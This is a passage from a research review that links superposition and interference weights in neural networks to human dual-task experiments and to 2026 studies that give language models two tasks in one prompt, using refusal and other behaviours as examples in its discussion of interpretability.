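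The researchers suspect that language models can store so many facts largely because facts share circuits. A model doesn't need separate circuits to store that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that Paris is the capital of France, because one set of neurons could handle every fact that leads to the answer "Paris". If so, the main obstacle to removing a single fact would be that its circuit also serves other facts, and finding better directions wouldn't solve that.

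### Do trained networks compute in superposition?

A design shows what weights can do, but it doesn't show that training will produce such weights. One apparent example of training producing computation in superposition turned out to be an artefact.

In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to compute 100 functions, one for each of its 100 inputs. Each function was a ReLU, which returns a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Only a few inputs were active at a time. Without superposition, the network could have used one neuron for each of 50 functions and ignored the other 50 functions. Its error was lower than that approach would give, so it seemed to be computing more functions than it had neurons.

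Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this success to a side effect of the network's design. A connection that bypassed the hidden neurons added a small random mixture of the other inputs to each output, so the network was in effect learning to handle both this mixture and the 100 functions. When they removed the mixture, the advantage vanished. A network already trained with the mixture also lost its advantage as soon as they fine-tuned it without one. Shi and colleagues note that these results come from single runs, and Bhagat and colleagues could not fully explain how the network used the mixture. But removing the mixture is a convincing test, because a network that was really computing all 100 functions should have kept its advantage.

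In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the leak. Their network still learned only half of the 100 functions when trained to minimise the average squared error, as is usual. When they minimised the fourth power of the error instead, it learned all 100 about equally well.

Raising errors to the fourth power penalizes large errors much more than squaring them does. Suppose a network can either make an error of 1 on one function and none on another, or an error of 0.7 on both. The squared errors add up to 1 and 0.98, so the two options are nearly equal. With fourth powers, the totals are 1 and 0.48, so spreading the error is clearly better.

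Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out how the trained network does this. Each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 inputs. When they moved one input's pattern of activity onto another input's neurons, the strongest output became the one for the second input in every pair they tested. The best alternative without superposition had about 26 times the fourth-power error. However, the network's outputs are systematically too small, because weaker outputs also leak less into the others.

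Stefan Heimersheim worked on all three papers, so this is more researchers correcting their own work than a dispute between rival groups. Borobia and colleagues found a similar effect of the error measure in 400 small networks with up to 400 neurons. The noise between features was 19 to 32 times the theoretical minimum with squared error, but almost exactly at the minimum with fourth-power error.

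Squared error does not always prevent superposition. Networks that Elhage and colleagues trained with squared error learned to store extra features, and some learned to compute absolute values with shared neurons. The task and the network's design also matter. Language models train with another measure, based on the probability they give to the correct next word, so neither result for the 100 functions carries over to them directly.

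In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons to compute the AND of every pair of 100 inputs, which makes 4,950 outputs. Exactly three inputs were active at a time. Theoretical designs for this task limit noise by connecting each neuron to only a few inputs, but in the trained network every neuron was connected to every input and contributed to every output.

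In this network, each connection from an input to a neuron has one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups: one with positive weights for both inputs, one with negative weights for both, and two with one of each. Adding the two matching groups and subtracting the two mixed groups gives a result close to zero unless both inputs are on. The other inputs add noise, but averaging over hundreds of neurons removes most of it.

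Newgas found that training spread the work across all the neurons even when there were enough to give each pair its own, so a shortage of neurons was not the only reason for the sharing. With ten or more active inputs, training tended to produce cruder solutions.

It would be hard to remove a behaviour from a circuit of this kind by ablating neurons, because ablating a few would barely affect any output and ablating many would damage every output. The circuits in the multi-layer design are easier to target because each uses only a small fraction of the neurons.

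The difference may come from depth. Newgas's network has only one layer of ReLUs, so noise cannot build up from layer to layer. In preliminary experiments by one of the researchers behind the hand-written network, one-layer networks also failed to develop sparse connections until their inputs were noisy, as they would be in a later layer. This suggests that circuits in deep networks may be more compact than those in the smallest examples, though nobody has shown this for a language model.

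Shi and colleagues describe a proof that, even with random weights, a suitable network lets a linear readout recover the AND of every pair of inputs. This creates another problem for experiments that read functions out of a network, because a probe might detect a combination such as "asks about explosives and claims to be a teacher" even if no later part of the model uses it.

### Interference weights

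Superposition also makes it harder to understand a network by reading its weights. A researcher follows the weights from one feature's direction to that of a feature in a later layer to work out how strongly the first drives the second. When directions overlap, almost every pair of features is connected, and many of these connections are only by-products of the overlap. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, calls them interference weights.

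For a rough calculation, suppose two layers each store 10,000 features as random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, and the real connections between them have a strength of 1. There are 100 million pairs of features, and a typical by-product connection has a strength of about 0.03. Under a normal approximation, about 157,000 by-products are stronger than 0.1, counting both positive and negative ones. Real connections with a strength of 1 are still easy to identify, but one with a strength of 0.1 could not be distinguished from the by-products by its strength. Someone looking for the causes of a refusal might find a link from "this text is in Hebrew" and build a theory around it, although the link does nothing useful.

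Olah and colleagues showed the effect in a network that stored 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained it twice from different random starting points. The real connections were strongly positive both times, but the interference weights in the two trained networks were unrelated. In a second kind of network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not have separated them.

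A researcher can tell them apart in more principled ways, by removing one connection at a time and checking whether the network's error rises, or by comparing the weights with those the network would learn if it had enough room for every feature. Both methods need far too much computation for a large model, because the number of connections grows with the square of the number of features, and ten million features make 100 trillion pairs. Rules that need less computation, such as keeping the connections with the largest average effect, looked promising in the small networks.

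Whether interference weights matter for safety depends on the danger. They affect what the network does, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. Anyone defending a model against such attacks therefore can't ignore them. Olah and colleagues think the real connections probably matter much more for working out whether a model has learned to pursue a harmful goal, because training didn't favour the interference weights. They aren't fully convinced of this, and they suggest that the answer may determine whether anyone can ever understand a whole model from its weights.

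Even a perfect filter would not always separate one circuit from another. Olah and colleagues give the example of two features that share one dimension, one positive and one negative. If both need doubling, a single weight of 2 is enough. That weight is a real part of both circuits, so deleting it to disable one also disables the other.

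## What human dual-task experiments show about shared capacity

Researchers can't read the connection strengths in a person's brain as they can read the weights in an artificial network. Psychologists therefore usually test whether two tasks share capacity by having a person do both at once and comparing their performance with how they do on each task alone. The loss of speed or accuracy is called the dual-task cost. Because the person already knows both tasks, it measures multitasking rather than multi-task learning.

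If a person or a model does worse at one task while doing another, that does not prove that the tasks share a part. For example, if a language model refused harmful requests less reliably while doing sums, that would not be enough to show that refusal and arithmetic use the same circuit. Psychologists have argued for decades about when it is sound to infer a shared part from this kind of interference, and their experiments show several ways the inference can go wrong.

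### Two stimuli and a shrinking gap

The most common experiment presents two stimuli in quick succession, each with its own task. *Advancing an account of hierarchical dual-task control* (Hirsch and Koch, 2024) describes a typical case. Participants first judged whether a tone was high or low, and then whether a letter was an X or an O. The letter appeared 100, 400 or 800 ms after the tone. People took 444 ms to respond to the letter at the longest gap, 525 ms at the middle gap and 737 ms at the shortest. In such experiments, the gap usually makes no difference to the first response. Psychologists call the slowing of the second response the psychological refractory period effect.

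Most explanations divide each task into three stages: perceiving the stimulus, choosing a response and carrying it out. In the bottleneck account, which the psychologist Harold Pashler defended, people can perceive stimuli or carry out responses for two tasks at once but can choose only one response at a time.

Suppose each task needs 100 ms for perception, 200 ms for the choice and 100 ms for the movement, so it takes 400 ms alone. The second stimulus appears 50 ms after the first. The first choice lasts from 100 to 300 ms. The person has perceived the second stimulus by 150 ms, but has to wait another 150 ms for the first choice to finish before starting the second. The second response therefore takes 550 ms instead of 400. Each millisecond added to the gap between the stimuli shortens the wait by a millisecond, until there is no wait at a gap of 200 ms.

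Real results don't follow this pattern exactly. In the tone and letter experiment, the second response was still getting faster between gaps of 400 and 800 ms. One likely reason is that the stages take longer on some trials than on others, so the second choice may have to wait for the first on one trial but not on the next, even when the gap is the same. Hirsch, Koch and Bock (2026), in *Dissociating Task Selection and Response Selection in Dual-Task Contexts*, tested 44 people and found that the time between the first response and the second stimulus predicted the speed of the second response better than the gap did.

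### Taking turns or sharing

The best evidence for a bottleneck is that responses slow even when the two tasks use different senses and different parts of the body, so competition for the same sense or body part can't easily explain the delay. Experiments in which people respond to a tone by speaking and to a picture by pressing a key have produced delays above 200 ms. Pashler (1994) concluded that the bottleneck covers choosing actions and probably retrieving memories, and that preparation, perception and timing add separate kinds of interference.

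The limit may also apply to storing memories. Hensen, Koch and Hirsch (2026), in *Visual-manual response selection produces dual-task interference in auditory-verbal memory encoding*, asked people to memorise spoken items while responding to pictures. Participants remembered fewer items when each one came 300 ms after a picture rather than 700 ms. Memorising can also slow responses. In *Adjustments of balance control during cognitive dual tasking*, people responded more slowly to a tone when they had just seen something they had to remember. This looks just like the usual slowing of a second response, although the first task required no immediate response.

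The main rival to the bottleneck is capacity sharing, which David Navon and Jeff Miller, and later Michael Tombu and Pierre Jolicoeur, developed. In this account, two choices can proceed together, but they divide a limited capacity and so each goes more slowly. With the illustrative times above and an equal split, the two accounts give these response times, each measured from its own stimulus:

| Gap | First response, taking turns | First response, sharing equally | Second response, either way |
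|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 400 ms | 550 ms | 550 ms |
| 100 ms | 400 ms | 500 ms | 500 ms |
| 150 ms | 400 ms | 450 ms | 450 ms |
| 200 ms or more | 400 ms | 400 ms | 400 ms |

In both accounts, the choosing stage is fully busy until it finishes both choices, 500 ms after the first stimulus, so the second response comes at the same moment. The slowing of the second response, the best-known result in this field, therefore can't distinguish between the two accounts.

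The steady speed of the first response seems to favour taking turns over sharing capacity. But experimenters normally tell participants to give the first task priority. Someone who could share capacity, but followed this instruction by giving all of it to the first task, would produce the same response times as someone whose bottleneck forced them to take turns.

Averages may also hide what people do on single trials. In *Trial-level sequence modeling reveals hidden dynamics of dual-task interference*, den Otter, Dame and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the electrical brain activity of 24 people who judged a colour and then a tone. They used machine learning to estimate when three mental operations began in each task. With a gap of 1,200 ms between the colour and the tone, the first task's operations nearly always came first. With a gap of 300 ms, six different orders occurred, and in five of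 them the second task began before the first task's last operation. The average time of the first response was nearly the same at both gaps (567 ms at the short one and 571 ms at the long one), so it did not reveal these different orders.

Den Otter and colleagues also found that the first response was slower on trials where the tasks overlapped, and concluded that the second task had interfered with the first. The slowness could instead have caused the overlap. If the first task happens to be slow on some trial, more of it is unfinished when the second stimulus arrives, so the tasks overlap. The variety of orders is good evidence against a single fixed routine, but the slower responses are weaker evidence of interference.

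### Separate resources and crosstalk

The theories that tasks take turns and that they share capacity both assume a single central limit. Christopher Wickens proposed instead that people have several separate resources, such as one for seeing and one for hearing. In his theory, two tasks interfere more if they need the same resource, which explains why it is easier to drive while listening to the radio than while reading a map.

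Experiments with three tasks give this account some support. *Multi-tasking costs in triple-task performance despite dual-task preparation* (Stefani, Sauter and Mack, 2025) describes an earlier study in which people responded to a circle's position with a hand, to its colour with a foot, and to a tone by speaking. They often made the two visual responses within 100 ms of each other. The two visual tasks may have competed for visual processing, but people may also have held back one response until the other was ready. In the 2025 experiment, 13 people who had practised single tasks and pairs of tasks for up to nine sessions started with an advantage over 14 unpractised people. The advantage shrank over the following sessions, and both groups still performed worse when doing several tasks at once.

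In *Network Neuroscience of Human Multitasking*, Mueckstein, Hilger and colleagues (2025) had people report whether a square and a tone were on the left or the right. People made errors on about 20% of dual-task trials when they pressed a key for the square and spoke for the tone, and on 42% when they spoke for the square and pressed a key for the tone. Separate resources for each sense and type of response cannot explain this difference, because both versions need sight, hearing, a hand and a voice.

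One possible explanation is crosstalk, in which information from one task leaks into the other when the two have similar content. People expect to hear their own voice when they speak, and that expectation may get mixed up with the tone if the tone belongs to the other task. Brain scans from the same project support this. When people did the tasks one at a time, activity patterns in the auditory cortex overlapped for the two tasks in the harder pairing but not for those in the easier pairing. This overlap is better evidence of sharing than worse performance on combined tasks alone, because it was measured separately.

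The overlap seems to be local. In 64 people, Mueckstein and colleagues found no evidence that the tasks in the harder pairing had more similar patterns of connectivity across the whole brain. In a later, unplanned analysis, they linked the extra drop in performance to connections between frontal and auditory regions.

Doing two tasks at once can slow people more when the tasks' content conflicts, even with the same stimuli, eyes and hands. In an experiment described by Hirsch and Koch, people heard a tone in one ear, looked towards that side and pressed a key there. Doing both slowed responses by 42 ms. The slowdown rose to 197 ms when people crossed their hands and had to respond to a left tone, for example, by looking left and using their left hand to press a key on the right.

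Crosstalk is the account closest to the graph model of task conflict, in which tasks interfere through the representations they share. But Mueckstein and colleagues' participants had learned all four pairings of sense and response, so the graph model would predict the same result for both versions. The results differed, which shows that interference depends on how strongly tasks overlap as well as whether they do.

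Crosstalk also gives people a reason to do tasks one at a time, even if they could do them together. In some models, people can choose two responses at once but delay one to keep the tasks from interfering with each other. This strategy can produce the same response times as a fixed limit on choosing responses.

### Can practice remove the cost?

If a fixed bottleneck causes the cost of doing two tasks at once, practice should reduce that cost only by making each stage faster. In *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance*, Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues (2001) aimed to show that practice could remove the cost. Eight students answered low, medium and high tones by saying "one", "two" or "three", and pressed one of three keys to show where a circle appeared. The tone and circle came at the same time, neither task had priority, and fast answers earned money. The researchers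 excluded one student who made too many errors.

The single tasks came either in blocks of their own or mixed in with dual-task trials. These were the average response times in milliseconds:

| Task and session | Alone, in its own block | Alone, in a mixed block | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone, session 2 | 604 | 655 | 725 |
| Tone, session 5 | 445 | 447 | 456 |
| Circle, session 2 | 306 | 338 | 352 |
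| Circle, session 5 | 279 | 282 | 283 |

After about 2,000 trials of each task, the remaining slowdowns of 11 and 4 ms were too small to distinguish from chance. However, the experiment had seven participants, so it couldn't rule out small slowdowns.

A bottleneck could also remain without causing any delay. The circle task was much faster than the tone task, so people might have finished choosing a key before they had to choose a word. Suppose perceiving the circle takes 80 ms and choosing a key takes another 70 ms, while perceiving the tone takes 150 ms. The key choice then ends exactly when the word choice begins, so both tasks use the same bottleneck without delaying each other.

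Schumacher and colleagues then told the same people to give priority to the tone task, and presented the circle 50 to 1,000 ms after the tone. A large slowdown returned at the shortest gap, and errors on the circle task rose from 2.6% to 12%. They argued that the instructions caused the slowdown, because a fixed bottleneck would also have slowed people in the earlier experiment. But a bottleneck can explain both results. If the tone choice takes 170 ms in the example above, it ends 320 ms after the tone. When the circle appears 50 ms after the tone, the circle choice could start at 130 ms, so it waits 190 ms.

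Their third experiment is harder to explain this way. Eleven new people used a more confusing set of keys, which made the two tasks about equally slow. By the sixth session, five of them slowed by an average of about 14 ms when doing both tasks together, while four still slowed by about 171 ms. Schumacher and colleagues attributed the difference to daring and cautious strategies. However, people who were slower at the single tasks slowed much more when combining them (a correlation of 0.81). A bottleneck would also produce this pattern, since slower choices mean longer waits.

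Later experiments cast more doubt on perfect sharing. *Virtually no evidence for virtually perfect time-sharing* (2004) reports two experiments that minimised features of the earlier studies that might have hidden interference between the tasks, and both found interference. Torsten Schubert, Roman Liepelt and Tilo Strobach had people practise judging a circle's size and a tone's pitch for up to 12 days. People became much faster, but even small changes to the tasks made them slower and less accurate, as the trade publication Carrier Management (2026) reported. The researchers concluded that a hidden bottleneck remained. The decline could also mean that practice had built separate routes that worked only for the practised tasks. The most informative change would be to delay one stimulus just enough to make the two choices coincide.

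People also improve at combining tasks. Bender, Filmer and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic, continuous multitasking training leads to task-specific improvements but does not transfer*, gave 39 people six sessions of training in tracking a moving target and identifying shapes. One group practised both tasks together and the other practised them separately. Having to track the target made people less accurate at identifying the shapes. In the group that practised both together, this loss fell from about 17 percentage points before training to 9 afterwards, while in the other group it went from about 15 points to 16. Becoming faster or more accurate at each task alone therefore can't explain all of the benefit.

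One explanation is that practice improves a scheduler, a process that decides which task goes when. Schubert, Liepelt and colleagues (2017), in *Transferability of Dual-Task Coordination Skills after Practice with Changing Component Tasks*, describe the theory that people learn this coordination only by doing two tasks together, and that the skill doesn't depend on the particular tasks. The evidence for a fully general scheduler is mixed. Bender and colleagues found that practice didn't help with other tasks that involve choosing or stopping an action, and they report earlier findings that it helped with a new pair of tasks only if one task stayed the same.

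### What changes in the brain

Practice might also reduce the cost by separating the tasks' representations. In 2015, Kelly Garner and Paul Dux tested this by scanning 100 people before and after a week in which each completed 3,024 practice trials. Half practised identifying shapes and sounds, separately and together, while the other half practised searching for a letter on a screen. The dual-task cost fell by 293 ms in the first group (95% confidence interval 228 to 358) and by 79 ms in the second (47 to 112) (Garner, Garrido and Dux, 2020, *Cognitive Capacity Limits Are Remediated by Practice-Induced Plasticity*). The difference between the groups was large, accounting for 24% of the variance that other effects had left unexplained.

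Garner and Dux trained a classifier, much like the probes used on artificial networks, to tell from brain activity which of the two tasks a person was doing. According to the University of Queensland (2015), the tasks became easier to tell apart only in people who had practised multitasking, and the people whose patterns separated the most also improved the most. The separation occurred in parts of the frontal and parietal cortex and in the putamen, a structure deep in the brain. Practice at multitasking also made the tasks easier to tell apart in Ravi and colleagues' drone networks.

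The tasks may have shared neurons even though their patterns were distinct. Each measurement covered a block of brain about three millimetres across, which contains many neurons, and superposed tasks can have distinct patterns too. The separation may also have accompanied the improvement without causing it. When Garner and colleagues later modelled how these regions influence one another, they traced part of the drop in performance during multitasking to communication between the putamen and the cortex. They note that a region missing from their model could have produced the same result.

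Musslick and colleagues found that sharing speeds up learning but hinders multitasking in small networks. If the same holds in people, more overlap should help them transfer what they have learned to other tasks. Wards, Ehrhardt and colleagues (2024) tested this in 178 people in *Stimulating prefrontal cortex facilitates training transfer by increasing representational overlap*. Most practised multitasking for four days while receiving either a weak electric current through the front of the head or a sham version of it. People who received a 1-milliamp current on either side improved more at a visual search task they hadn't practised than those who received the sham. For the harder searches, the results were 11 to 123 times more likely if the current had an effect than if it had none (the Bayes factor).

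In the group with current on the left, people improved more at visual search if their two practised tasks became harder to tell apart in the scans. The correlations ranged from −0.45 to −0.58 in five regions, and four of them differed reliably from those in the sham group. The finding fits the theory but is fragile, because Wards and colleagues examined 41 regions and only some of the results held when they drew the regions slightly larger. The group with current on the right also improved at visual search, but its improvement was not linked to greater overlap between the tasks, so overlap can't be the general reason stimulation helped.

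Wards and colleagues did not reproduce the link between separation and a smaller multitasking impairment. Among 122 people who had practised multitasking, the correlation was 0.12, and the data were nearly four times as likely if there was no correlation as if there was one. But these people had completed only about a third as many practice trials as Garner and Dux's participants, and the impairment had barely shrunk in the groups that received current, so there was little improvement for separation to explain. The human evidence that separation reduces the impairment therefore comes mainly from the 2015 experiment.

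### When a cost is evidence of a shared part

Being ready to do a second task can slow people down on the first, even when the second doesn't occur. Early in Schumacher and colleagues' first experiment, the tone task took 121 ms longer when people did it with the circle task than when they did it in a block of its own. On tone-only trials mixed in with the dual-task trials, it took 51 ms longer, so that part of the slowing came from being ready for two tasks. The other 70 ms came from doing both. To separate these two effects, an experiment needs single-task trials mixed at random with the dual-task trials, as well as single-task trials in separate blocks.

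The experiment also has to measure speed and accuracy on both tasks. Someone who responds quickly on one task by neglecting the other may appear unaffected by doing both if the experimenter looks only at the first. Using different senses and responses for the two tasks removes simple physical conflicts, such as having to look in two places at once.

To distinguish a shared part from a scheduling strategy, an experimenter can vary which task has priority, let people respond in either order, and reward them for working in parallel. If the interference between tasks disappears under some instructions, it is unlikely to come from a fixed limit, provided the tasks' critical stages still overlap in time. The distinction matters for removing a behaviour, because a scheduler that two tasks share may play no part in doing either one alone. The tasks could then interfere with each other and still have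 separate circuits.

Even a drop in performance that persists after these checks may only mean that the second task is demanding. Testing whether the tasks use a suspected shared part requires a comparison task that is just as difficult alone but does not use that part. If refusing a request and solving chemistry problems share a representation of explosives, chemistry problems about explosives should disrupt refusal more than equally hard problems about something else. Mueckstein and colleagues' experiment comes close to this design because it varied the overlap between tasks while keeping the same senses and responses.

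When doing two tasks together does not worsen performance on either, the result is no easier to interpret. The tasks may use separate parts, share a part that has spare capacity, or use the same part at different moments, as in the example with the circle and the tone. To test for spare capacity, an experimenter can make both tasks harder until any shared part would run out. To test for use at different moments, the experimenter can shift the stimuli in small steps so that every stage of one task coincides at some point with every stage of the other.

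Hirsch and colleagues found that switching from one task to another took as much extra time when the two tasks overlapped as when they didn't. They concluded that switching tasks and choosing responses might rely either on separate processes or on one limited process that never has to do both at once.

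## Language models given two tasks in one prompt

The dual-task method works on language models with little change. The experimenter puts both tasks in one prompt and usually measures accuracy instead of speed. Several groups ran such experiments in 2026, and most found that models performed worse when given both tasks than when given one. Better controls remove some of this difference, and much of the rest is hard to interpret.

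A language model given two tasks in one prompt can do them one after the other. It writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so if someone asks for a poem and a sum, it can finish the poem before it starts the sum. It can also look back at the prompt at every step, so it doesn't have to hold the second task in memory while it does the first. A person who sees a circle and hears a tone at the same moment has neither advantage.

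The second task also makes the prompt longer, and extra text can lower accuracy even if it contains no task. A fair test therefore needs a control prompt of similar length that adds little or no work.

### Counting while carrying a second load

The experiment with the best controls is in Dai and Fan's *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (2026). They gave models a row of identical items and asked how many there were. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. Across 205 models, the median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627.

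Counting identical items suits a dual-task experiment because written notes help a model little. The items all look the same, so the model cannot use a note to mark its place in the row. In 77 models that can run with or without written reasoning, turning the reasoning on did not change the median counting capacity, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens.

In the dual-task experiment, Dai and Fan put another task before the row of items. The model had to reply with two numbers, first the answer to that task and then the count. One task was a pointer chain, in which each entry gives the next one to look up. In the others, the model had to apply a rule to a row or grid of digits and report how many target digits resulted. These rows and grids were 60% of the size the model could handle when given the task alone. The two controls were a grid of similar length with the answer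 printed in the prompt, and a passage with a multiple-choice question about one stated fact.

They measured each condition five times in two models. Alone, Gemini 3.7 Flash counted to 357 on average and Claude Sonnet 5 to 95. The table gives the capacity in each condition as a fraction of those values:

| Added before the items | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with printed answer (control) | 0.91 | 0.93 |
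| Passage and question (control) | 1.03 | 0.90 |
| Pointer chain | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Rule on a row | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Rule on a grid | 0.81 | 0.89 |

The clearest drop in capacity occurred when Claude Sonnet 5 had to follow the pointer chain. Its capacity fell to between 62 and 64 items in all five measurements, and it followed the chain correctly almost every time. However, its capacity also dropped to 63 in one of the five measurements with the passage, so the chain may make an otherwise occasional failure happen regularly.

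The evidence that the grid affected Gemini 3.7 Flash is much weaker. The model's results with the grid differed from its results when counting alone (p = 0.03), but not reliably from its results with the control grid (p = 0.24). This was also one of six combinations of task and model, which makes a single p-value of 0.03 less convincing.

Claude Sonnet 5 seemed to count almost as well as usual when it also had to do the grid task, but it got the grid right only 65% of the time. Scoring only the count would have missed this loss of accuracy.

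When capacity was first measured, once per model, the rule on a row appeared to cut it by 36% in one model and 28% in the other. With five measurements, neither drop was larger than those in the controls.

Dai and Fan also tried three models with downloadable weights, but the experiment failed on them. The models solved the row and grid tasks in at most 7% of cases, so they were hardly doing a second task. Yet the controls alone reduced counting capacity to 0.78 of its normal value in one model when given the passage, and to 0.56 and 0.52 in another when given the two controls. Without those controls, the drop in counting capacity would have looked like strong evidence that counting shares a resource with the other tasks.

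*Multimodal Task Interference* (2026) examines models that switch tasks in the middle of a conversation about text and images. It compares them with models whose earlier conversation concerned the same task, which separates the effect of switching from the effect of having a history. Previous work used models with no earlier conversation as the control.

### Small extra jobs

Adding a second task to a prompt can improve a model's performance on the first. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) gave five open models the same problems with and without a small extra task. The extra task was to remember three words, count how often "the" appeared, or multiply 34 by 26. They used 200 problems of each type.

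When models had to remember three words while solving maths word problems, the average accuracy of four of the five models fell from 95.8% to 92.4%. The fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from 58.5% to 73.0%, so the average across all five barely changed, from 88.3% to 88.5%. Llama also improved by 11.5 points when the added task was the multiplication. A limited resource shared between two tasks can't explain an improvement. The extra instructions may have changed how Llama approached the problem or laid out its answer.

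Scores fell more on problems that required the model to infer a rule from examples, from 45.0% to about 39–41% with each extra job. However, the prompt with no extra job was also shorter and required one fewer answer, and the study did not control for these differences. Gupta and colleagues scored only the main problem, so a model could have kept its score up by neglecting the extra job. The prompt also asked for the extra answer at the end, so a model could solve the main problem and write its answer before multiplying 34 by 26.

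### Formatting rules and arithmetic

An instruction about form is a different kind of second task, because the model has to follow it while doing something else. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) combined a writing task with a rule such as "use no commas" or "end with this phrase", then added questions from standard tests to the prompt. A program checked whether each reply followed the rule.

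The three models followed the rules 86–89% of the time with no added question and 67–72% of the time with five added arithmetic problems. The baseline is sensible because it uses the same writing task and the same wording of the rule. But the longer prompts also led to longer replies, which gave the models more opportunities to break a rule.

Mittal also tested whether the rules harmed the arithmetic. These were the percentages of correct answers:

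| Arithmetic task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One problem, no rule | 93.3 | 87.8 | 94.4 |
| One problem, with a rule | 85.9 | 84.4 | 83.3 |
| Three problems, with a rule | 26.7 | 76.7 | 64.4 |
| Five problems, with a rule | 53.7 | 77.8 | 61.1 |

When o4-mini had one problem to solve, adding a rule lowered its score by 7.4 points. The paper's most striking result, o4-mini's fall from 93% to 27%, compares one problem without a rule to three problems with a rule. No model had to solve three problems without a rule, so that fall can't be attributed to the rule alone.

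It's hard to know how much of the remaining drop comes from having three problems. If a model has to get all three right, and its mistakes are independent, 93.3% accuracy on each problem would give only about 81% on the set. The scoring program also took the last number in the reply as the answer, so a number in a required postscript could make a correct reply count as wrong. Replies were limited to 2,048 tokens, which for a reasoning model such as o4-mini includes the hidden reasoning. But o4-mini did twice as well with five problems as with three, and it should have done worse if the cause were a shortage of tokens or the difficulty of handling more problems.

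Many failures to follow the rules look more like misunderstandings than overload. In one example, o4-mini had to write a rap song that ended with "Peace!", with no words after it, and then summarise a news article. It ended the song correctly but broke the rule by writing the summary after it. In another, DeepSeek-V3.1 avoided commas while rewriting a sentence but used two in the arithmetic task that followed. Both models applied the rule only to the first task.

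A prompt with a prominent rule at the start and a reminder at the end brought compliance back to 90–100%. This may not mean that the models had merely lost track of the rule, because the prompt also left out the original writing task and so gave them less to do. With an added trivia question, replies averaged 248 tokens instead of 558. In a smaller experiment, Mittal varied only the reminder, with one to five rules per prompt, and compliance rose by just 2 to 6 percentage points on average.

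### Sentences mixed with sums

Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, tried to make arithmetic and sentence comprehension overlap by mixing the two tasks word by word. Their prompts began with text like "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender". The model had to do the sums and answer a question about the sentence, such as whether the bartender blended the cocktail.

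Half the sentences described something plausible and half something absurd, such as a cocktail blending a bartender. People under cognitive load tend to rely on what usually happens rather than on grammar, so they misread absurd sentences more often. The experiment tested whether a second task widens the gap in accuracy between plausible and absurd sentences.

In one comparison, the model read the sentence without any sums. In the other, it read the same mixture of words and sums but was told to ignore the sums. The second comparison is important because it keeps the jumbled text but removes the extra work of doing the sums.

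GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini generally had a wider gap when they did the sums than when they ignored them, although o3-mini and o4-mini still answered nearly all the questions correctly. The other four models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3) did worse on absurd sentences once the text was jumbled, and doing the sums made no clear further difference. Comparing these four models' results only with those on clean sentences would have made the effect of messy text look like the effect of a second task.

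The results for the first three models are still not clear evidence of competition. The instructions were to prioritise the sums and write out their answers before answering the question about the sentence. A model that followed this order had finished the arithmetic by the time it answered the question. Its answer also came after the written sums, which were absent when the model ignored the arithmetic. The wider gap could come from that extra text or from the instruction to prioritise the sums. A useful further control would give the model the completed sums, so that the same text came before the answer but the model had no arithmetic to do.

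Emura and Sugawara also ran the experiment on people, who had to type the answer to each sum as they reached it. The gap between plausible and absurd sentences was 2.5 percentage points with clean sentences, 3.5 with sums to ignore and 6.4 with sums to do. This matches the pattern in the three models, but only 14 of the 33 participants met the inclusion criteria, and the researchers considered the sample too small for statistical tests.

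### More than one capacity

Research on memory interference casts doubt on the explanation that all these experiments suggest, which is that a second task uses up some of a model's limited capacity. In this research, the model does a single task in which similar pieces of information compete.

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) showed 39 models a list in which each of 46 categories, such as "visual art", received a new value up to 300 times. They then asked for either the first value or the latest one. Psychologists call it retroactive interference when later values make the first harder to recall, and proactive interference when earlier values make the latest harder to recall. The list was the same for both questions, so its length can't explain any difference in accuracy between them.

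Every model resisted retroactive interference better than proactive interference. With 300 values per category, the models recalled the first value 25% of the time on average and the latest 3% of the time. The number of parameters accounted for 49% of the differences between models in resisting retroactive interference, but only 6% for proactive interference, which was not statistically significant. Models' scores for resisting the two types of interference were weakly correlated, at 0.21 (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.49). The reasoning model o1 came joint first on one score and 35th on the other.

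The model sizes are uncertain estimates, because companies seldom publish them. GPT-5 and its much smaller version GPT-5 nano are both listed at 2.5 trillion parameters, which can't be right. An earlier study of fewer models, which Chattaraj and Raj cite, did find that size predicted resistance to proactive interference, accounting for 26% of the differences. Scores for the latest value also varied from nearly zero to nearly perfect between lists, and this noise weakens any correlation. The two kinds of interference might still be two limits within one process. But a model's score on one is clearly a poor guide to its score on the other, so a single "capacity" score would be misleading.

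Gupta and colleagues found a similar result using the models' activations. They trained a small classifier on these activations to recognise when a prompt was harder because of how it presented the problem. The classifier recognised prompts with an extra task almost perfectly when its training had included such prompts, but did little better than chance when it had been trained only on other complications, such as shuffled sentences or irrelevant material.

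### The same mistake from different causes

Identical mistakes can have different causes inside a model. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) studies a memory test in which a model sees a series of letters and judges whether each matches the one a fixed number of places back. Like people, models often say "match" when the letter appeared at a nearby but wrong place. They might be looking up the wrong position, or they might find the right letter but other letters then interfere with the decision.

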